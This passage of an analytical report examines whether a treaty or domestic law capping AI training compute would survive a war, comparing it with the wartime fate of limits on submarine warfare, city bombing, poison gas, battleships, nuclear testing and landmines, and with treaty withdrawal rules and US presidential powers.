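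Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme in the hope that the United States would give up. American officials believed they were far behind but couldn't see how far, and they hurried to catch up. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The first Sputnik satellite, in contrast, was a public demonstration, and the two countries were close competitors. President Eisenhower had not prioritised speed, but after the launch he pushed the American programme forward, and a US satellite reached orbit four months later.

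War would make a mistake like the missile gap more likely, because governments would have to guess what their enemies could do. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A government that lifted a compute limit because of a similar mistake might learn of its error only after its rival had responded.

These models concern what rivals know about each other's capabilities, but inspectors under a compute limit would mainly show whether a rival is complying. In the models by Gan and by Abraham and colleagues, evidence that the rival is complying makes cooperation easier. The two kinds of information are hard to separate completely, since an inspector who counts chips also learns something about how fast their owner could advance. But an inspector can confirm that a data centre is not training a new model without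 revealing how good the existing ones are. *AI race*, an online encyclopedia entry, warns that the finding that ignorance can be safer could encourage rivals to be secretive and make trust harder to build. A state that hid its compliance along with its capabilities would give its enemy another reason to lift the limit first.

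## What happened to earlier arms limits when war came?

Governments under pressure may not reason about a compute limit as carefully as models of a race assume, so it helps to look at how they have treated other arms limits. Between the world wars, diplomats and the public singled out three kinds of warfare as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities, and poison gas. Limits on all three existed when the Second World War began. Germany largely abandoned the submarine limit within about a month, and the bombing limit collapsed within a year. The limit on using gas in battle held between the major European powers until the end of the war.

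### Submarine attacks on merchant ships

Under the rule, as given in the law journal article *Submarine and Place of Safety*, a warship may not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. Lifeboats count as safe only if the sea is calm enough and land or a rescuing ship is near. A submarine is safest when it attacks without warning from under water, but to obey the rule it had to surface, within reach of aircraft and guns.

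Some accounts date the rule to 1930 and others to 1936. Diplomats had already approved similar rules at the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, but the resulting treaty on submarines and gas never took effect. The rule became binding through the London Naval Treaty of 22 April 1930, most of which was to lapse after 31 December 1936. The *Procès-Verbal* of November 1936, usually called the London Protocol, restates the rule and notes that it has no time limit. The protocol took effect on 6 November, the day it was signed (UK Government, *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*). By July 1938, 11 signatories and 37 other countries had accepted the rule (Hansard, 1938).

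*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) describes how the limit broke down in Europe. Hitler hoped to avoid war with Britain and the United States, and his navy ordered its submarines to follow the rule strictly. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Britain called the attack deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the Protocol. German submariners then cited those measures when they asked for permission to attack freely. By October they were attacking British ships largely without restriction. Britain did the same to German ships in the spring of 1940.

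The United States had entered the First World War partly over unrestricted submarine warfare, but it reversed its position within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, Admiral Harold Stark sent the order "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare" at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack began. Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, had already given a similar order. According to the Naval Submarine League, he did so two hours after the first Japanese strike and consulted nobody.

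The change was less sudden than it looked, because the navy had debated it for months. The Naval War College and experienced submariners had argued for unrestricted attacks, according to Doughty (2016), a review of submarine officer Joel Holwitt's history of the decision. Holwitt rejects the common view that the navy adopted them only because of Pearl Harbor, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review*. Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl* adds that the navy's lawyers accepted that such attacks would violate the Protocol and prepared justifications based on necessity, reprisal and total war. A government could prepare to lift a compute limit in the same way, with a legal argument and a training plan ready years ahead, and its rivals might not notice until it announced the decision.

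### The bombing of cities

No treaty protected cities from bombing in the Second World War, but Britain and Germany agreed at the start to spare civilians and undefended cities. The understanding lasted between them for more than eight months. Historians disagree about whether Germany had by then broken the limit elsewhere, because Warsaw and Rotterdam may have counted as defended cities when German aircraft attacked them.

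On the night of 11 May 1940, during the German offensive in the west, British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach, possibly without government permission. Four days later, ministers approved a bombing offensive against Germany. Germany didn't retaliate at once. Hitler reportedly assumed somebody had panicked under the pressure of the battle.

The two sides still avoided each other's capitals. Then, on the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 British bombers set out for Berlin. The reprisals that followed ended any hope of restraint.

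Churchill had good reason to suspect an accident, because so small a raid made little sense as a deliberate change of policy. In July he had also shown an interest in bombing Berlin, with 1 September as a planning date. Legro finds little direct evidence for the theory that Churchill wanted to draw German bombers away from British fighter airfields. Legro gives more weight to the Royal Air Force (RAF), which had taught since the First World War that bombing could win a war by breaking the enemy's morale. Its leaders had pressed for an offensive since the invasion of France, and Britain was better prepared to bomb Germany than to attack it in any other way. As late as 7 May, Churchill had opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Britain was weaker in the air.

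The two sides abandoned the bombing limit in steps over more than three months, and neither had to announce that it was giving up the whole limit. Governments could abandon a compute limit in the same way, by first allowing further training of existing models and later allowing much larger runs.

### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, and Britain and Germany exchanged promises in 1939 not to use it first. Both expected a gas war and prepared for one. Germany murdered vast numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps, but the major European powers did not deliberately use it against one another in battle.

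Germany and the Allies had plenty of excuses to start using gas against each other in the Second World War. Polish troops used mustard gas while defending a bridge in September 1939 and killed several German soldiers, but the German army assumed that the Polish high command hadn't ordered it, and stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 twelve German soldiers had mustard gas wounds after fighting Soviet forces, but their commanders decided that the evidence was too weak to act on. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The gas reached sailors in the water and drifted over the town. The Allies tried to hide the accident, and when they couldn't, they prepared a statement that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first.

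Fear of retaliation is one explanation. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore reports that Japan was using gas in China, because a British response might have led to Japanese gas attacks on India. When Churchill promised Stalin to use gas against Germany if Germany used it on Soviet troops, British commanders were alarmed, partly because they couldn't have checked a Soviet report of a gas attack.

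Gas also suited neither side's way of fighting. Germany relied on fast armoured advances, and gas would have clogged its supply lines and slowed its own troops. In 1944 the RAF didn't want to carry gas in place of explosives and incendiaries, which it knew and trusted.

Restraint in gas warfare lasted even through Germany's collapse in 1945, when its leaders had little left to lose. German forces used scarce transport to move their gas away from the advancing Allies, to avoid giving them a pretext for gas attacks. Legro cites the historian Frederic Brown's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end and that his officers didn't carry them out. If so, the limit held because Hitler needed the cooperation of officers who expected to outlive him.

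### Did military culture decide which limits fell?

Legro explains all three outcomes by organisational culture, meaning an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. If a forbidden weapon fits those beliefs, officers plan for it, stress its advantages and treat an enemy's accident as an attack, whereas they play down the same kind of accident if the weapon doesn't fit. German submariners had trained to hunt merchant ships, while the British navy valued battleships and thought little of submarines. In December 1939 a British submarine found the German liner *Bremen* within easy range, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the rule required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. The liner was carrying troops, so the submarine could lawfully have sunk it without warning.

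Legro tests this cultural explanation on seven British and German outcomes against three rivals. One is friction, the idea that accidents in war are random. Another is the security dilemma, in which each side escalates because it fears the other will strike first. The last is the view that armed forces always favour escalation once a war has begun. By his scoring, culture predicts all seven outcomes, and the view that armed forces always favour escalation predicts three. Friction and the security dilemma each make a clear prediction on six outcomes and get two right.

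That is an impressive score, but Legro assigned the predictions himself and knew the outcomes. He also didn't score simple deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate, and it explains the restraint over gas about as well as culture does. The best evidence for culture over deterrence is that in 1944, when India was no longer at risk, British commanders still refused to accept the evidence that Japan had used gas. Legro (2014) argues in *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* that wartime decisions are a hard test for his theory, because most scholars expect material concerns to matter most in war.

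If Legro is even partly right, a government's reaction to an unexplained data centre would depend on who briefed the cabinet. Officials who had spent years promoting military AI would probably see a violation, and might exaggerate what a larger model could do. Commanders who wanted the chips for their own operations would have a reason to accept an innocent explanation.

### A century of compliance and violation

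Legro's cases all come from one war, while *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case covers how one state treated one enemy on one of nine subjects, such as prisoners, civilians or chemical weapons. Morrow's team searched histories and press reports and graded violations by severity and frequency. Of the 947 cases with usable evidence, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high compliance, 21 percent low compliance and 6 percent almost no compliance.

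Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow argues that this is because any armed soldier can kill a civilian against orders, while soldiers can use gas only if their commanders supply it. When individuals break a rule, it is hard to tell whether their government is trying to comply. A compute limit set near today's largest training runs would resemble the gas limit, since nobody could break it without a huge data centre. But a company with a few hundred hidden H100s could exceed the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and foreign governments might not know whether the company's own government had approved.

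The two sides in a war usually complied to a similar degree. In 93 percent of the matched cases, their compliance differed by no more than one grade on a four-grade scale. Each side responded more strongly to the other's violations if both had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification on its own made democracies comply more but had little effect on other states. An agreement on compute might therefore restrain the United States partly because it had committed itself, and China mainly because it expected the United States to respond to violations.

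Violations tended to come early. The daily risk that a state would commit its first violation of a rule fell by more than half within a month and to about an eighth of its starting level within a year. A state had about a 15 percent chance of breaking a given rule in the first month, more than 30 percent by six months and more than 40 percent by one year, if the war lasted that long. Once the enemy had broken the rule, the chance of a violation in response within five days was about five in six. Morrow warns that the data don't prove that these responses were retaliation or show how large they were.

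This timing counts against the idea that governments mostly break limits out of desperation. Morrow found only nine cases in which a state committed the first serious violation of a rule after more than a year of war, and in five of them neither side was clearly ahead. The best example of a state trying to avoid defeat is Iraq, which used mustard gas against Iran in 1983, and even Iraq wasn't close to losing. Leaders who expect to lose power may still gamble, but breaking most of the rules in the data would not have saved a losing state. A leader might think a new AI model more likely to do so.

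A more common motive was an advantage that the enemy couldn't match. Morrow examined 17 cases in which a state unexpectedly broke a rule early and often. In at least 11 of them, breaking the rule helped that state more than its enemy, even if the enemy did the same. Italy bombed civilians in Ethiopia, which had too few aircraft to respond, and Japan used gas against China, which had no gas of its own. The American submarine campaign was riskier, because Japan could have used its own submarines against the ships supplying US forces in the Pacific. It didn't, and the United States gained a huge advantage. For a compute limit, the equivalent would be a state with far more usable chips than its enemy. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the weaker state is more likely to race.

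Morrow tested whether states punish violations on one subject by breaking rules on another, and found no regular pattern. Of 28 possible links, five were statistically significant at the 10 percent level, when chance alone would produce about three, and two of the five were in the opposite direction from retaliation. This is encouraging for a compute limit, because a government whose enemy was bombing its cities wouldn't necessarily respond by lifting the limit.

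### Limits that ended in a crisis

Most of the rules in Morrow's data restrict conduct in battle. Limits on building or testing weapons are more like a compute limit, and several ended before the parties fought each other.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Japan's allowance was three-fifths of Britain's or America's, which many Japanese naval officers resented. After Japan had seized Manchuria and failed to win equality in talks, its government gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on 31 December 1936. By then Japanese designers were already working on the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. The navy began building it in November 1937. Rivals had a long warning, and the ship did not enter service until December 1941, five years after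 the limit ended. Finke notes that none of the agreements in his survey, which includes the Washington treaty, specifies conditions that would end the whole agreement. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave, as several of Russia's neighbours have recently left the Ottawa convention on landmines.

The nuclear test moratorium ended with much less warning. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. No treaty required the pause, so each relied on the others' declarations. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. In July 1961, as tension grew over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would start again. The Soviet Union announced the decision at the end of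 August and resumed testing on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

A programme on that scale needed a lot of preparation, and Soviet scientists did at least part of it while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks but needed almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union therefore gained a lead of several months, even though the United States discovered the change immediately. Under a compute limit, a state that had quietly prepared its data, code and staff could gain a similar lead.

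New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. In February 2023, a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation and blamed Western support for Ukraine. The treaty provided for withdrawal but not for suspension. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, but it refused inspections and stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld data of its own. The treaty expired in February 2026, when its one permitted extension ran out.

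For a compute limit, the suspension may be a more useful warning than the expiry. Russia claimed to be keeping the limit while it removed the means of checking. In Gan's model of a pause on AI, less monitoring can be enough to make cheating worthwhile. Two governments could therefore end up lifting a compute limit even though neither had announced that it intended to exceed it.

### Would a compute limit have what saved the gas limit?

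A limit might have survived because the enemy could respond in kind, because the state's own officers saw little value in the weapon, or because the state wasn't ready to use it. The table compares the main cases on all three explanations, though several entries are judgments.

| Limit, and who was restrained | What happened | Could the enemy respond in kind? | Value in the eyes of the state's own officers | Readiness |
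|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, Britain and Germany | Held | Yes | Low | Stocks and plans, but low priority |
| City bombing, Germany | Held for some months after British raids | Yes | Low | Few suitable aircraft |
| City bombing, Britain | Fell from May 1940 | Yes | High | Better prepared than for any other attack on Germany |
| Submarines, Germany | Fell in about a month | Only a little | High | Trained crews, but few boats |
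| Submarines, United States | Fell in hours | Yes, but Japan did not | High | Planned in advance |
| Nuclear tests, Soviet Union | Fell in 1961 | Yes, but slowly | High | Prepared before the announcement |
| Training compute | Untested | Yes, after some months | Uncertain, possibly very high | Depends on chips, staff and preparation |

The outcomes best fit the explanation that limits hold when what they forbid has little military value. Fear of retaliation probably helped to prevent a gas war, but it didn't stop Britain from bombing Germany or the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons. Lack of readiness protects limits even less. Germany had only 26 ocean-going submarines in September 1939, about a third of which could be on station at once, and their commander thought he needed 300. The shortage made the campaign less effective at first, but Germany still broke the limit on submarine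 warfare.

The threat of retaliation would give a compute limit some protection, because a rival could lift its own limit too. But retaliation with gas would have done harm within days, while a rival's new model might take months to do any. A government that expected to win before then, or to stay ahead of its rival, would have little reason to fear retaliation.

Low military value would probably not protect a limit on AI training compute. Governments would have agreed to the limit because they thought more powerful AI could change the world, which is also a reason to want such AI in a war. Generals may be less impressed than politicians, though. The RAF refused to give up bomb loads for gas, and an army that depended on existing AI models might refuse to give up its chips for a training run that could fail.

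How unready a government would be to train above the limit would depend most on how the limit was designed. The German submarine campaign suggests that a government might lift the limit even if training couldn't start for a long time, but the delay would give other governments time to respond.

### Where the comparison fails

The wartime limits restricted the use of existing weapons. A submarine captain could break the rule with the torpedoes on board and gain an immediate advantage. A government that lifted a compute limit would have nothing new to use until the training was finished. This delay makes lifting the limit within hours of an attack less useful, but it also gives a government expecting a long war a reason to start early, which is when most violations in Morrow's data occurred.

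Violations of a compute limit would also be harder to detect. Victims of a bombing or gas attack know at once, which helps to explain why responses were so fast. A foreign government might learn of a secret training run only after the model was finished, or never. Nuclear tests are a closer comparison, because they were part of weapons development. But large tests gave off signals that could be detected around the world, while a training run can look from outside like ordinary work in a data centre.

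Experience also restrained the use of gas, and a compute limit would lack that support. Many officers had seen gas used in the First World War and knew that it had failed to break the stalemate. Nobody has used the AI that a compute limit would prevent, so nobody can know from experience whether it would win wars, fall short of expectations or escape its owners' control. Advocates of lifting the limit could promise almost anything, because their opponents would have no past failure to cite.

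The wartime limits were also easier to restore than a limit on training compute would be. An air force that bombed a city by mistake could stop the next day, and in several of Legro's cases the other side accepted the accident and kept to the limit. A state that had trained a forbidden model could promise not to train another, but its enemy would have to assume that it still had the first one.

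## Can treaties and domestic law delay a lifting?

Nobody can untrain a forbidden model, so a legal delay helps only if it comes before the training starts. Even a delay of a few months could give a frightened government time to learn that a suspicious data centre was harmless, and give other states time to prepare. Treaties can require a state to wait before withdrawing, and domestic law can require a leader to get someone else's consent first. In past crises, governments have obeyed some of these rules and ignored others.

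### Notice periods and "extraordinary events"

Most arms treaties let a party withdraw after a period of notice. Under a typical clause in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, a party could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Each party judged for itself whether events were serious enough, so in practice it had to do little more than explain its decision and wait.

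| Agreement | Notice before leaving |
|---|---|
| New START, nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months |
| Finke's proposed compute agreement | 4 months |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months |
| Ottawa landmine convention | 6 months, or the end of the state's armed conflict if that is later |
| Scher draft | 12 months, and the state must give up or disable its large chip clusters |
| Nuclear ban treaty | 12 months, or the end of the state's armed conflict if that is later |
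| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, with no exit before the end of 1936 |

The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and left six months later, as the treaty required. It lost little by waiting, because its new defences were years from completion. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it argued that it had only that one day of notice left to give, and left at once. As Finke notes, many other parties to the treaty still don't recognise the withdrawal.

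A notice period doesn't stop a state from preparing to leave a treaty's limits behind. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. It suspended its obligations the same day, accusing Russia of cheating, and tested a missile with a banned range 16 days after the treaty ended. A state leaving a compute agreement could likewise spend the notice period rehiring specialists and preparing data, then start training on the first day it was allowed to.

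But its rivals could do the same, which may be the main benefit of notice. In Gan's model of a monitored pause, a state is tempted to defect by the chance to advance while the other side does nothing. A state that announced its exit months ahead would mostly give up that chance.

### Leaving without using the clause

A government that doesn't want to wait can look for another legal ground. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, sets out the general rules for these grounds. China is a party to it, while the United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept many of its rules as customary law.

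If a treaty says nothing about withdrawal, a party can't leave without the consent of all the others, unless the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Under either exception, the party must give at least 12 months' notice. A treaty without a withdrawal clause can therefore be harder to leave than most treaties that have one.

A state can get out of its obligations faster if another party commits a material breach, which the Vienna Convention defines as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, a material breach entitles the other state to suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with more parties, any other party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. A secret training run above a compute limit would almost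 certainly be a material breach, and expelling the inspectors probably would be too.

An unexplained data centre would not be enough to justify suspending a compute agreement without evidence of what it was doing. The Vienna Convention lets treaties set their own rules about breaches, so the agreement could forbid suspension until its technical body had reported on the evidence. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes part of such a procedure, requiring an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The drafters hope this is fast enough for other states to wait for a ruling before they act, but concede that no agreement can make a state wait if it thinks its security is at stake.

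The last important ground is a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. These conditions are so strict that no international tribunal has found them satisfied since the Vienna Convention took effect, according to Robert Kolb, a professor of international law, in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026).

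Finke suggests that these conditions might be met if an outside state had a realistic chance of overtaking the parties in AI. But negotiators of a compute limit would surely discuss that danger, so it could hardly be unforeseen. The same goes for war between the parties.

Under the Vienna Convention, a state that relies on breach or changed circumstances must notify the other parties and wait three months for objections, "except in cases of special urgency". If any party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. A government at war would claim urgency. The Convention also leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty, so a compute agreement meant to stay in force during a war would need a clause providing for that.

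### The landmine convention in a real war

The Ottawa convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", including war. Article 20 lets a party withdraw on six months' notice, but if the party is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. Article 17 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule with 12 months' notice. No state has tried to leave the nuclear treaty, so the landmine convention is the only real test of such a rule.

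Russia never joined the Ottawa Convention and has used mines widely in Ukraine, which did join. In June 2025 Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that this gave Russia an asymmetric advantage and restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). A withdrawal would have had no effect until the war ended, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention, a step its text doesn't mention. The one-sentence notice to the other parties, United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025), dates the suspension from 17 July and cites the Vienna Convention without naming an article.

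Ukraine's draft law justified suspending the Mine Ban Treaty by citing changed circumstances, according to Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025). Ukraine said it had joined the treaty trusting in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and couldn't have foreseen a war with Russia. Human Rights Watch replies that Ukraine could have foreseen some war, and had accepted a treaty that applies in every war.

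Kolb is less sure. In his view, the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have. He also argues that even if the right to leave a treaty includes the right to do something milder, such as suspending it, the milder step would have to meet the same conditions as leaving, so it too would have to wait for the end of the war. He concludes that Ukraine couldn't suspend the convention with immediate effect, though he leaves some room for the argument from changed circumstances.

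Other parties, including Norway, Austria, Belgium, New Zealand and Colombia, objected formally. Switzerland announced its objection on 17 October, three months after the suspension, in the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). In December the annual meeting of the parties ruled that the convention doesn't allow suspension and that Ukraine still had to obey it, as Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports.

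The ruling came five months after the suspension and didn't change what Ukraine did. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that Ukraine has since acquired, made and used new anti-personnel mines. Some are 3D-printed or dropped by drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The clause kept Ukraine in the convention, and under Ukraine's draft law the suspension would end after the war.

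Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, lawfully withdrew from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Their withdrawals took effect after six months because they were at peace. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028.

If a treaty bars withdrawal during a war, a state that fears war has a reason to withdraw before it starts. Under a compute limit, states might start rushing to leave during the first serious crisis over Taiwan, and each departure would alarm the others. But these departures would be public and come with notice, which is better than a state secretly exceeding the limit or deciding to abandon it on the first day of a war.

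Russia had never accepted the landmine ban, so Ukraine got nothing from it in return for complying. If both sides in a war belonged to a compute agreement, as the United States and China might, each would have something to lose from ending it. So the landmine case is a better guide to a war against an outsider that already has plenty of chips.

### How hard should it be to leave?

Finke proposes a compute agreement that would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any party could also leave by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice, a period Finke bases on how long data centres take to build. About 70% of the 86 agreements Finke uses for comparison require longer notice.

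Construction times matter less in a war between the parties, because both already have large data centres. The time needed to prepare and complete a training run matters more. If preparation takes one to three months, four months' notice would let the other side prepare in time to start training when the departing state does. Notice wouldn't protect a state that had lost its specialists or whose data centres the enemy had bombed.

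Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which no party could leave for about 14 years, and to the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM and Non-Proliferation treaties. Without that right, a state could ordinarily leave only when the five-year term ended. Two enemies could still end the limit earlier by consent, but neither could lawfully do so alone unless it could show a breach or a fundamental change of circumstances.

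The Scher draft, by contrast, has no end date and sets much harsher terms for leaving. A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice by citing extraordinary events, but during those months it must move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment out of the country or make them permanently inoperable. Afterwards, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence, the remaining parties may sabotage or bomb the facilities. The draft describes these terms as going beyond what can readily be found in earlier treaties.

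Such terms make lawful withdrawal pointless for a government that wants a stronger model, because it would have no chips left to train one on. It would do better to break the agreement and keep the chips. The 12 months might therefore delay only a state that was leaving for another reason. The threat of force might still deter a violation, but that deterrent doesn't depend on a withdrawal clause.

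Strict terms may also keep states from joining. Finke argues that governments will want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that an agreement that leaves them too little freedom is more likely to be broken. He cites *Exit, No Exit*, a 2010 study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, on withdrawal terms as an incentive to join. Kolb likewise argues that states may stay out of a convention on the laws of war if they fear it will bind them while they fight an enemy that never joined.

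Suppose a great power has a 60 percent chance of joining a treaty with lenient terms and, if it joins, a 50 percent chance of keeping the limit through a war. The chance that it does both is 30 percent. If stricter terms raised the chance of keeping the limit to 65 percent but lowered the chance of joining to 40 percent, the combined chance would fall to 26 percent. Ukraine's experience suggests that stricter terms could raise the chance of keeping the limit by even less than the 15 percentage points assumed here.

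The membership of the two treaties with wartime clauses doesn't settle whether states would accept such clauses. The nuclear ban treaty has 75 parties, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026), and none of them has nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine convention either. But these states object to the bans themselves, and would probably have stayed out whatever the exit terms. The landmine convention now has 162 parties, including Lebanon, which recently joined during a conflict.

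### An agreed increase instead of an exit

A treaty can also loosen a worried state's obligations without releasing it from them entirely. The London Naval Treaty of March 1936 did this with an "escalator clause". The United States, Britain and France limited new battleships to 35,000 tons, but Japan had walked out of the negotiations, and they didn't want to be stuck with small battleships if Japan built large ones. The clause let a party exceed the limit if an outsider did, but only as far as its security required. The party had to tell the others exactly what it proposed and why, and then consult them for up to three months about keeping the increase small.

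In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building anything larger, and Japan refused to say. They invoked the clause on 31 March and signed a protocol on 30 June that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Britain said it would stop at 40,000 for the time being, while the United States built the *Iowa* class at the new limit. Their suspicion was correct, but they had underestimated Japan, which was already secretly building the *Yamato*, a ship far larger than either limit allowed.

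The treaty's limit on battleship guns would also rise automatically, from a calibre of 14 inches to 16, if Japan hadn't accepted the lower figure by April 1937. Japan didn't accept it, and the Americans switched their new ships to 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns and kept them to avoid a delay. A state that plans carefully around the lower limit may therefore gain least when the limit rises.

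A compute agreement could copy the idea. If the technical body found that an outsider was training above a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, the limit might rise to 10²⁷ for every party after a short consultation. Governments that feared falling behind would have a lawful response, and the monitoring would continue. Developers would also have less catching up to do after a single step than after complete removal. The Scher draft's emergency power to change thresholds is quicker but doesn't restrict the size of the change.

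The comparison with battleships has limits. A battleship took years to build, so three months of consultation mattered little, but a stronger model might take only three months to train. A bigger battleship was also no more dangerous to its owner. If states had adopted a compute limit because they feared losing control of AI, a rival's violation wouldn't make the next tenfold increase any safer. An outsider could also force the limit up by breaking it or pretending to break it.

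The naval treaty's escalator clause was meant for peacetime. Another article let any party at war suspend whichever obligations it chose, as long as it promptly told the others. When Britain and France went to war in September 1939, they could therefore lawfully drop the remaining limits at once.

### Can Congress hold a president to the limit?

Leaving a treaty wouldn't let American companies train larger models if a separate American law still forbade it. Friedman recommends domestic legislation that can survive a change of leader, and notes that a president has to deal with Congress, the courts and the private owners of data centres. A president would face these obstacles when removing a limit as well as when creating one, though not to the same degree.

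The treaty itself would be the weakest obstacle. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty and doesn't say who may end one. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had the power to do so. Later presidents have left treaties, including the ABM Treaty, without asking Congress.

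In December 2023, Congress tried to stop presidents from withdrawing from NATO on their own. The law requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and bars federal spending on an unauthorised withdrawal. A similar law for a compute treaty could at least make the president's authority to withdraw doubtful. The spending ban would do less, because private companies could pay for their own training runs.

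An earlier law of this kind failed to delay the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. In 2019 Congress required the government to warn it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later called the requirement unconstitutional. The United States left in November 2020, and the next administration didn't rejoin.

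Congress could put the compute limit in a statute, which a president can't repeal. If the limit rested on an executive order instead, a president could revoke it in a day. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. He could have revoked a cap on training compute just as quickly.

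A president can also decline to enforce a statute. In January 2025 a law took effect that barred American companies from distributing the video app TikTok while its Chinese owner kept control. The next day, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he later extended the instruction repeatedly. Even so, Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores for more than three weeks, until the attorney general assured them that they wouldn't face penalties. AI companies might likewise hesitate to exceed an unenforced compute limit if a later government could prosecute them, and perhaps hesitate longer if private citizens could sue.

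In wartime, a president could turn to emergency powers over industry. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work. The Act could quickly free the chips in a commercial data centre, but it doesn't clearly allow a president to order something that another statute forbids. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so.

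The steel companies sued because they opposed the seizure. An AI company that wanted to train a larger model would have no reason to sue, and it is unclear who else could. A ruling after eight weeks might also come too late, because the largest known data centre could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight days. A court would therefore have to intervene during the preparations.

None of this would restrain a president and a Congress that agreed with each other. Congress can repeal its earlier statutes, and fear can make it act quickly. It authorised military force three days after the attacks of September 2001. Ukraine introduced, passed and signed its law suspending the landmine treaty within days and without public consultation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa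 Convention* reports that 299 of the 334 members present voted for the law and no party objected. A legislature is more likely to delay a lifting when a leader wants it on weak evidence than when the country has just been attacked.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

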